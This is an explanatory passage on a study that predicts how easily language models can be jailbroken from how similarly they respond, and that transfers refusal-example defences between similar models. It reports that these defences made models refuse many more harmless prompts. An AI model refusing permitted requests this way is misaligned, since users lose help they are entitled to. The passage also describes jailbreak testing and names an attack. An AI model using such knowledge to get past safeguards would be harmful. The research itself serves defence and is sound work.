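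Testing every attack on every model is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the results. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied 82 models from 24 providers. They sent the same m prompts to each model and converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models, i and j, is then

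distance = √[(1/m) × sum over the prompts of ‖response of i − response of j‖²]

One method places models on a map, with models that give similar answers close together. It predicts that a new model will be easy to jailbreak if its neighbours are. The best predictions combined the map with the attack success rate on the few prompts the new model had received.

The researchers tested how well the method picked out the most vulnerable quarter of the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25. It scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, whereas a full test needs 2,622. The map is most useful with about five prompts, where it reduced the average error by around five percentage points. With 50 or more, it adds little because simply counting successes does almost as well. Harmless prompts worked about as well as typical harmful ones, so a developer could get a rough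 estimate without asking for anything dangerous.

The method predicts an average over a fixed set of prompts, so it could easily miss a narrow weakness, such as GPT-OSS-120B's vulnerability to Mousetrap. Helm and colleagues also used only the last message of attacks designed as conversations, which probably made some of those attacks weaker.

Success rates also varied widely within a single model, from 22% to 80% on Gemma-3-4B across 100 system prompts. A published result for a model may therefore not hold for a product built on it, because companies usually write their own system prompts.

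The map can also help a developer choose a defence. The researchers tested defences that place an example of a refused request before each prompt. Borrowing the defence that had worked best on the most similar model cut the attack success rate by 32.7 points, compared with 28.6 when the defence came from a model by the same provider. When a model judged the responses instead of a keyword rule, the gap narrowed, with reductions of 22.1 and 21.2 points. The defences also made models refuse far more harmless prompts. On the models for which the researchers had chosen them, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 73% to 41%.
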